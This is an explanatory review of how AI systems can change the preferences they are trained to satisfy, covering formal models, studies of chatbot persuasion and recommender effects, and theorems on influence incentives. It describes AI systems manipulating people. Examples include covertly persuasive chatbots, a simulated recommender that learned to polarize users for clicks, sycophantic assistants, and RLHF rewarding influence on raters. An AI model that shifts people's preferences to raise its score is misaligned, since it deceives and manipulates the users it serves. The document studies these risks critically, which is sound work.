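# Which preferences an AI should satisfy when its own actions change them

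## Why is "satisfy the person's preferences" ambiguous when the AI can change them?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Developers commonly collect evidence of people's preferences, condense it into a numerical score and train the system to raise that score. This assumes that each person has one fixed set of preferences. But preferences change, and an AI system that talks with someone every day, chooses what they read or orders their food can change them. Telling such a system to satisfy the person's preferences is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the preferences the person had before the system acted, the ones the system helped to bring about, or some other set that the person never actually had.

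*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

Alice made both requests. If the assistant refuses the second, it overrules an adult who is telling it what she wants for dinner. If it places the order, it does what she asked it not to do and makes her first request useless, because she meant that request for the moments when she would want to break it.

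One option is to follow the latest instruction. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had a rule like this. According to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, later instructions outranked earlier ones from the same level of authority, so Alice would get her fast food. OpenAI's more recent guidance puts more weight on understanding the person. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's picture of what someone prefers. If anything, this makes the choice harder for Alice's assistant. If it remembers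 her well, it has good evidence of two conflicting preferences, and more evidence of each would not settle which one it should satisfy.

In the second half of the example, the assistant influences how Alice changes instead of only observing it. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best strategy for that goal is to ignore her first request and support an unhealthy eating routine. Alice ends up satisfied and sincerely approves of how she got there. But when she made her first request, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

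Choosing between the two Alices resembles finding a fair compromise between two people with different wishes, as Carroll and colleagues grant, but the assistant's choice also helps determine which Alice will exist. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of their paper, had proposed in 2019 that an AI's objective should be to maximize the realization of human preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) objected that any such attempt is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. In their conference abstract, Carroll and colleagues go further and call the current alignment paradigm ill-posed, because it leaves open both whose interests count (the past, current or future self's) and which kinds of influence are acceptable.

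### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the AI acts, and a reward function. The reward R(s, a, s′) is a number measuring how good it is to take action a in state s and end up in state s′. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps, where H is called the horizon. Alignment researchers use R to represent how much a person likes what the AI does. Because there is only one R, "the best policy" has a definite meaning.

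Carroll and colleagues extend this to what they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. The addition is the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions: preferences, beliefs and moods. A DR-MDP has five parts:

- S, the states that the outside world can be in;
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person can be in;
- A, the AI's possible actions;
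- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a separate reward function for every θ in Θ.

Because T covers θ as well as s, an action can change the person's state of mind just as it can change the world. Any R_θ can also score any step, including steps where the person is in a different state of mind. We need this to express Alice's first request, because it is a judgment she makes in one state of mind about what the assistant should do when she is in another.

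The reward function R_θ represents how a person in state θ would evaluate every possible step, as measured by the best available technique for learning what someone likes. Carroll and colleagues point out that one would hardly expect the same result from applying that technique to the same person twice, eighty years apart.

For each θ taken alone there is a best policy in the usual sense, namely the one with the highest expected sum of R_θ over the H steps. If some policy is best by all the reward functions at once, the AI can simply follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no such policy exists. In symbols, there is no policy π that maximizes

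E[ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

for every θ in Θ, where Θ contains only states of mind that the person could reach under some policy or other.

A change of preferences does not always produce ambiguity. If Alice goes from mildly liking vegetables to loving them, her rewards change, but the best policy may well stay the same. Ambiguity can arise even if the AI knows every reward function and how each action shifts the person from one to another, as in the model. Real systems have to estimate all of this, but better estimates would not remove the disagreement between a person's reward functions.

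### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest example in the paper has one person, two states of mind and two actions. At each step an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy content ("influence") or leaves him alone ("do nothing"). If it influences him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state of mind, which is also where he starts. The outside world has a single state, so it drops out of the calculation. The rewards are these:

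| | do nothing | influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward function | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's reward function | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob does not want the content even for days when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoy it, while influenced Bob wants it even for days when he would no longer enjoy it.

In any plan for the H steps, changing one step from "do nothing" to "influence" lowers the total by 110 under natural Bob's reward function and raises it by 200 under influenced Bob's. Because these differences are the same at every step, the only best plan under natural Bob's reward function is to never influence him, and the only best plan under influenced Bob's is to influence him every time. The two plans differ at every step, so the example is normatively ambiguous at any horizon, even a horizon of one.

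Influencing Bob half the time doesn't solve the problem, because it is second-rate by both sets of numbers. Satisfying whichever preferences Bob has at the time doesn't help either. Bob starts out natural, so the AI does nothing, and he stays natural and never sees the content. The result is the same as never influencing him, which is the worst course available by influenced Bob's numbers. By satisfying Bob's current preferences, the AI has also determined which preferences he will have later.

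The ambiguity depends only on the order of the scores within each row. If influenced Bob were a conspiracy theorist who regretted it, and scored "do nothing" above "influence", the same policy would be best under both reward functions and the ambiguity would disappear. The sizes of the scores matter once someone adds natural Bob's to influenced Bob's, because adding them makes sense only if 10 points for the one and 100 points for the other are on a common scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether one can compare a person's selves in that way. Carroll and colleagues say only that the values are plausible as reports, since someone who strongly dislikes conspiracy theorists might well give a very low score to being shown such content, and perhaps the lowest of all to being shown it after having become one.

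Most people will immediately side with natural Bob, but nothing in the mathematics justifies that choice, as Carroll and colleagues show with a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energized Diana scores a nudge at +100, even on days when she is tired and won't want it, and being left alone at −100. The table is the same as Bob's except for the labels, yet many people who wanted the AI to leave Bob alone will at least hesitate over Diana. A general rule that uses only the table and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike. If the AI should leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch, the reason must be something the table omits.

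Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model's incompleteness, but they argue that nobody has a practical way to elicit everything that might be morally relevant and add it to the model, least of all as numbers. One omission they name is that R_θ scores what the AI does in the world but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. Bob therefore cannot report that he would mind *becoming* a conspiracy theorist, apart from how he feels about the content. People do have such opinions. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences are or should become, from preferences about how one's preferences form, and they consider meta-preferences essential to any ethics of preference change.

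### Four candidate answers

When an AI can change a person's preferences, someone has to choose which moment's preferences, actual or hypothetical, to use in scoring what the AI does at each step. This is the choice of a *time index*, and there are four main candidates.

- The *initial-preference score* judges every step by the preferences the person had before the AI acted, so it takes the side of the Alice who asked for help with her health.
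- The *current-preference score* judges each step by the preferences the person has at that step, and its near relative, the *final-preference score*, judges the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end.
- The *baseline-preference score* judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing, so it matters whether Alice would have given up on healthy eating anyway.
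- *Reflective endorsement* looks to what the person would approve of after informed and careful thought, which may be a state of mind that they never reach.

### Why not make the state of mind an input?

A reader who knows MDPs may think this machinery is unnecessary because Bob's state of mind is one more fact about the world, like the weather. People like having an umbrella in the rain and dislike carrying one in the sun, and a single reward function can represent both preferences by taking the weather as an input. By the same reasoning, the reward function could also take Bob's state of mind as an input and be written R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′).

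When the AI first shows Bob conspiracy content, he is natural before the step and influenced after it. The reward function needs one number for that step, but natural Bob would assign −100 and influenced Bob +100. As Carroll and colleagues note, the most straightforward reading is to use his state of mind at the start of the step, which gives −100 the first time and +100 for every repetition. But that is the current-preference score, one of the four candidates, and adopting it without argument arbitrarily ignores θ′. Choosing +100 for the first step would judge the AI's action by the preferences that action had just produced. If neither value is chosen, the reward function is undefined for that step.

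Satisfying the person's preferences works in the umbrella case because their view of when they should have an umbrella doesn't change with the weather. Even on a sunny day, they think they should have one when it rains. By contrast, Natural Bob thinks the AI should not show him conspiracy material on the days when he would be a contented conspiracy theorist, but on those days he thinks it should.

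The objection is partly right, and Carroll and colleagues prove the correct part as a theorem. For any rule that scores whole courses of events, including what happened to the person's mind along the way, there is an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. In this MDP, the state records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero at every step but the last, where it equals the score of the whole record. (Some rules need much less than the full record. The current-preference score needs only the present θ in the state.) A single reward function is therefore always available once somebody has picked the scoring rule. But this doesn't help anyone pick the rule, because each of the rival rules has a single reward function of its own.

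Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper function that captures what Alice *truly* wants and that both her requests distort. If there is one, they see two ways to find it. An AI could infer it from her behaviour by correcting for her errors and biases, but it would need to know which parts of her behaviour are errors. Franklin and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational an agent is and what it prefers; the observer has to add normative assumptions. The AI could instead ask Alice under conditions in which she would see everything clearly. The philosopher Roderick Firth, describing an ideal judge of this kind in 1952, thought that such a judge would have to be omniscient. Neither method lets the assistant avoid the choice on the evening when Alice asks for fast food.

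### Did a preference change, or a belief or a mood?

One could also deny that Alice's preferences changed at all. Perhaps she always wanted both to be healthy and to enjoy her food, and her request changed only because she got a reassuring test result, or because it was late and she was hungry. This objection relies on a distinction Franklin and colleagues draw between wanting, a state that aims to bring something about in the world, and believing, a state that describes how the world is. A new belief can change what someone asks for without changing what they ultimately want.

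Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief, bodily urges and satiation should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function. Their example is someone who does not want the AI to serve breakfast right after breakfast. If hunger is treated as part of the state of the world, hungry Alice and full Alice agree on the rule "serve me breakfast when I'm hungry", so the same policy is best according to both and there is no ambiguity. This suggests testing any mood by asking the person, both in that mood and out of it, what the AI should do in each case. If the answers match, the mood creates no ambiguity. Alice's craving for fast food fails the test because her first request was about the evenings when she would have that craving, and on those evenings she disagrees with the request.

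The distinction between a change in Alice's beliefs and a change in what she cares about matters most when choosing a remedy. Suppose Alice has come to believe that her health is fine. If she is right, she was misinformed when she made her first request, and she would presumably have withdrawn it had she known. If she is wrong, and especially if the assistant's reassurances produced the belief, its developers can score it by what Alice would want if her beliefs were correct, so that it no longer gains anything by deceiving her. This is still a normative choice, since it judges the assistant by beliefs Alice does not have, but it is a reasonably clear one. The same remedy does not work if the change is in how much she cares about a long life compared with a good dinner, because the earlier and later Alice would still disagree after her beliefs were corrected.

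The distinction matters much less for whether there is a problem at all. Developers can observe how people evaluate things through their clicks, ratings and comparisons. Wants, beliefs, moods and mistakes all affect those evaluations, and current techniques do not separate them. Interpreted literally, the results of these techniques imply that people prefer clickbait, that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, and that users like their chatbots to flatter them. An AI scored on people's evaluations can raise its score by changing whichever of these influences is easiest to change. In Alice's case, that was a worry about her health.

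The ingredients are also hard to tell apart in people, let alone in data. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of relevant findings from psychology and economics. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. The same person can express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, so an AI's attempt to find out what someone wants may itself affect the answer. The paper also sorts preferences into coexisting layers that can conflict: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. On that view, Alice may have had both the commitment and the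 craving on both days, with a different one dominant each time. That is probably closer to how people work than two successive Alices are, but the assistant still has to decide which layer to follow when choosing dinner.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same difficulty for moral judgments that people give as feedback for aligning an AI. When someone's judgments shift over time, the later ones may reflect better-formed preferences, in which case the AI should follow the shift. Or the person may have stopped deliberating over all the information in front of them, and then there is an argument for ignoring the shift. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the mechanism behind the change, which a record of the person's answers doesn't reveal on its own.

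## How far do people's preferences move, with and without AI influence?

Real people rarely change as completely or as fast as Bob does in the conspiracy example. Each study measures only one part of a person's cognitive state: preferences (such as whom they would rather confide in), values (such as how much achievement matters to them compared with tradition), opinions about policy, or beliefs about facts. A result for one part may not hold for the others.

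Because the studies use different scales, researchers often divide a shift by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile, and a shift of 0.1 to about the 54th.

### Movement that no AI caused

People's preferences change over a lifetime even without AI influence. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older adults care more about close relationships. Generations differ in their values, partly because they grew up with different degrees of economic security. Preferences can also change within moments. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. People who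 plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller one once it comes within reach, although they have learned nothing new.

*Moral Change or Noise?*, from November 2025, measured moral preferences in repeated sessions. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six pairs came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

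On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs. These figures include both people who contradicted themselves within one sitting and people who changed their minds over a week. To look for slower change, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often that person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random inconsistency should lower agreement equally at any gap, so some of the movement was probably real drift.

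People also differed a great deal. The researchers split the group at the median on both kinds of stability, which put 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. The stable people relied increasingly on whichever feature they considered most important, while the unstable people kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

AI models predicted the unstable group's choices less accurately than the stable group's. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher when a model was trained on one person's choices and predicted that person's other choices, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everybody's answers together. In three out of four tests, models of the unstable people also became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. An assistant's model of someone's preferences can therefore become outdated within two weeks, even if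 nobody tries to change those preferences. However, the participants were laypeople judging an unfamiliar problem, and preferences that people have held for years may well be steadier.

### After a single conversation

Several experiments have shown that one session with a language model can change people's opinions and beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarizes three of them. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of a model that favoured one side of a policy issue, and the writers' own opinions shifted measurably. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that short dialogues with a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Their result concerns beliefs, so it doesn't show whether anyone's underlying wants changed. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues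 found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was debating.

In all three experiments, the model had a side to argue. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested models without a side to argue. They asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think and not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

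Compared with the readers, those who had talked with a model shifted towards personal values over social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from higher ratings of self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Their reported concern for other people changed little, but it ranked lower by comparison. The difference from the readers had disappeared by the third dilemma, later in the same half-hour session.

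Exercises without AI can move values about as far. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values and found small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. The shift here is unusual because nobody was trying to cause it. But the conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift.

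Even a short-lived shift can matter if the person makes a decision while it lasts. It also complicates the current-preference score, because an assistant that checked what someone valued just after talking with them would partly be measuring the effect of the conversation.

When a chatbot does try to persuade, the change can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, using a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. For four other cases, they had neutral conversations with another chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was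 below.

Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days. In the cases where the chatbot argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other cases did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

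The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people rate something a second time. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a cleaner test.

The effects may also have differed in how long they lasted because the two experiments measured different things. Teng's participants rated the same acts again and could have remembered the arguments about them, while Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and answered general questions about their values. A conversation could change someone's judgment of nepotism for weeks without changing how much they value fairness.

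### After weeks of use

Longer trials are more informative about assistants that people use every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment on a chatbot platform with 3,160 recruited users. For eight weeks, some participants had an ordinary chatbot, while others had one instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion, such as when discussing the economy. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. At the end of the study, some users of the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same topic, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

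This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily reshape political opinions while hiding that it is trying to. But the chatbot had few opportunities to try because it had to hide the attempt, and the study does not show how long the larger shift would have lasted.

The clearest changes in the long trials are in how much people want to talk to an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Among the 981 people analyzed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

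The shift toward AI depended on the topic of conversation. The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those who kept to non-personal topics. Since the last group also used ChatGPT every day, getting used to the tool cannot explain the result. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis left out those who dropped out or used the chatbot too little, so the figures describe only people who kept using it.

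Some of this shift may be learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. People who had originally wanted a human rated the AI's emotional support much more highly after trying it. They may have wanted good support all along and changed their minds only about where to find it. But the AI could shape the evidence that persuaded them.

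An AI's manner can affect such preferences too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, or one that challenged them. Another group used no AI for the study. People still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, by 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on how much time participants spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility.

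Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship with the user. In the study, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Yet people who had used them ended the month 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship. They were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, though this is a change in belief rather than preference. The researchers found no benefit to emotional or social health.

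In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither the preference for companionship nor the belief about consciousness differed significantly a month later. Repetition therefore seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

Kirk and colleagues also traced how individuals changed. About 45% grew to like the AI more and to feel sadder when conversations ended, but 23% felt sadder while liking the AI less. For this second group, two measures of preference moved in opposite directions, so an assistant that tried to maximize enjoyment would treat them differently from one that tried to maximize demand. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of single interactions, where a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing.

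### Recommender feeds

Recommender systems influence people by selecting what they see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned US users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023. 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological one, on an index of policy priorities and opinions about current events. Switching had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on hostility between the parties.

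Turning off the algorithmic feed changed none of these political opinions among the other 3,760 or so users, who had already been using it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. The X experiment makes that result less reassuring, because a system can change people in ways that persist after they stop using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off, which likely explains why the effect persisted. But users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that made one easier to influence.

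### Short trials and missing baselines

*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people's long-term use of AI, notes that controlled studies of this kind typically run for weeks, and that people use a system differently when they know someone is recording them. We can't safely assume that the changes found in these studies would continue at the same rate over years of use. In Kirk's four-week trial, a relationship-seeking AI became less appealing while attachment to it grew.

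Most of the trials also lack a comparison with people who used no AI. Rahman's control group read AI-written text, Shi's month-long trial compared different topics of conversation with ChatGPT, and the covert persuasion study compared two chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues included a no-AI group, but it completed only the first and last surveys. The weaker preference for friends and family and the lower social satisfaction come from the weekly surveys, so these results compare a sycophantic AI only with a neutral one, not with having no AI.

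The missing comparison matters because preferences drift even without AI, as the kidney study found. To measure how far an AI has changed someone's preferences, researchers need to know how those preferences would have developed without it. The X experiment suggests that they cannot learn this by taking the system away from people who already use it. In a simulation, researchers can run the same simulated person again without the AI, but with real people they can only compare groups. Group averages can hide individual changes. If an assistant made half its users more cautious and the other half more reckless, the average could stay the same.

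The size of a shift does not show whether it was unwelcome. Many people would be glad to lose a false belief in a conspiracy, and some may be glad to discover that they can talk to an AI about their grief. Asking users which AI they prefer doesn't show whether a shift was unwelcome either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, the kind that had left people less satisfied with their social lives.

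*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue at length with balanced information, as an outside standard for judging a language model's influence. It compares how people's opinions on policy proposals change in these polls with how they change after talking with a model. A close match would reassure anyone who already trusts deliberative polls to change minds in an acceptable way. There is no equally obvious standard for judging a change in whom someone wants to confide in.

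## What follows if the AI is scored by current or final preferences?

A natural way to find out whether an AI has served someone well is to ask that person, either along the way or once the AI has finished. The current-preference score and the final-preference score turn these two habits into rules. If θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, the current-preference score is

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1,

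and the final-preference score is

Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), over the same steps.

The two scores differ only in the subscript on R, but the final-preference score uses the person's preferences at the end to evaluate every step, even those they hated at the time.

There is a case for scoring by current preferences, since the person living through a moment seems best placed to say how it is going, and for scoring by final preferences, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. But under either rule, an AI that can change people's preferences can also choose which preferences it is scored by.

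### Bob's case, worked through

An AI that satisfies Bob's current preferences one step at a time leaves him alone, but an AI that maximizes their sum over enough steps shows him conspiracy content. Natural Bob scores being left alone at +10 per step, so doing nothing for H steps totals 10H. If the AI shows him conspiracy content at every step, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each of the other H − 1 steps at +100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, which is more than 10H when H is at least 3.

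| Steps (H) | Do nothing, by either score | Always influence, current-preference score | Always influence, final-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under the current-preference score, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him from the third step on, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step. No mixed plan does better, because waiting to influence Bob loses 90 points a step, and if the AI later stops, the influenced Bob scores it at −100.

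Under the final-preference score, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, even with only one step. Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the end of that step, so he rates it +100, whereas natural Bob would have rated being left alone +10. The current-preference score counts natural Bob's objection once, but the final-preference score never counts it because Bob no longer objects by the end.

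A stronger objection would not protect natural Bob for long under the current-preference score. If he scored the first step at −1,000, influence would have the higher total from 13 steps on. At −10,000, it would have the higher total from 113 steps on, less than four months if each step is a day.

### Why a long horizon favours changing people

Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2024. Their theorem covers a person with two possible states of mind, original and changed, in a world where the outcome of every action is certain. The person changes only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the change is permanent.

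The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄ be the average score per step over an endless run:

r̄ = lim (1/h) × (current-preference score over the first h steps), as h goes to infinity.

Let r̄(changed) be the best average the AI can achieve after changing the person, and r̄(original) the best it can achieve without ever doing so. By the theorem, if r̄(changed) > r̄(original), so that the AI can satisfy the changed person at a higher average rate, then for a long enough horizon H the current-preference score creates an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy changes the person.

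Longer horizons favor influence because changing someone takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed number of points, C, while the benefit keeps growing. After the change, the AI earns an average of g = r̄(changed) − r̄(original) more points per step than under any policy that leaves the person alone. Over H steps its lead is roughly gH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/g. The proof can ignore the opening steps because a fixed loss averaged over infinitely many steps is zero. Since the model is finite, there is also a single horizon beyond which the influencing policy beats all the others. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same. With g = 90 and C = 200, influence scores higher once H exceeds about 2.2.

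The condition can hold whether or not the change is good for the person. They might be easier to satisfy because they have discovered a love of music, or because they have stopped expecting much. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. The player enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves carrying onions can do so three times per soup, while one who loves carrying plates can do so only once. If the player starts out loving plates, a robot scored by either current or final preferences has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up, carries onions instead and comes to like it.

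The theorem assumes that the AI finds the best policy, which may not happen in real training. It also does not imply that short horizons are safe, since some kinds of influence raise the AI's score immediately.

The current-preference score can even favour a change that both versions of the person reject. In another of the paper's examples, the original person gives 5 points for each step of being left alone and 0 for each step of being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both want the AI to do nothing, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the changed person scores both options higher.

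With the same numbers, the best plan under the final-preference score is odder. The AI leaves the person alone for nine steps and influences them on the tenth. This earns 245 points because the person's new preferences rate the first nine steps more generously, even though those steps are exactly what they would have been anyway.

### Which real systems use these scores?

Recommender systems that plan ahead are trained on something close to the current-preference score. Developers usually reward them for engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. A system that learns by trial and error to maximize total engagement is therefore maximizing a sum of responses from a user whose preferences may change along the way. Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues were writing did not plan ahead, but some chose each item by its predicted effect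 on a longer-term quantity, such as the total time a user would spend watching in that session. They show that under idealized conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the same policy as planning ahead.

Chatbot training is closer to scoring by final preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their judgments, then train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. The raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. If each word counts as a step, they judge the whole sequence by the preferences they have at its end. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches their formal model somewhat, and one could also treat the whole answer as a single step. When the rater is a paid annotator, as is often the case, training rewards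 influencing the annotator, and users are affected only because the same tricks work on them.

Feedback from users themselves removes that last complication. A thumbs-up after each message resembles the current-preference score, and a rating of the whole conversation resembles the final-preference score.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender would learn such a strategy by itself. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates someone's opinions to increase long-term engagement. To detect it, they compare the recommender's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people like. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence.

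In their simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earned reward when the user clicked. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers programmed users to become more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a 75% chance, after seeing content from the opposing side. This is a simplified form of an effect reported in studies of social media.

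The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. By the second half the users had become more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing articles. With right-wing users it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. The centrist user could not be polarized in this simulation, and the recommender showed that user what they already liked. It used the same three phases with extreme users who were not included in training.

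This is a small example of the theorem's reasoning. At the start, each right-wing article gets the recommender about 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, but polarizing the user can add up to 0.35 expected clicks to each later left-wing article.

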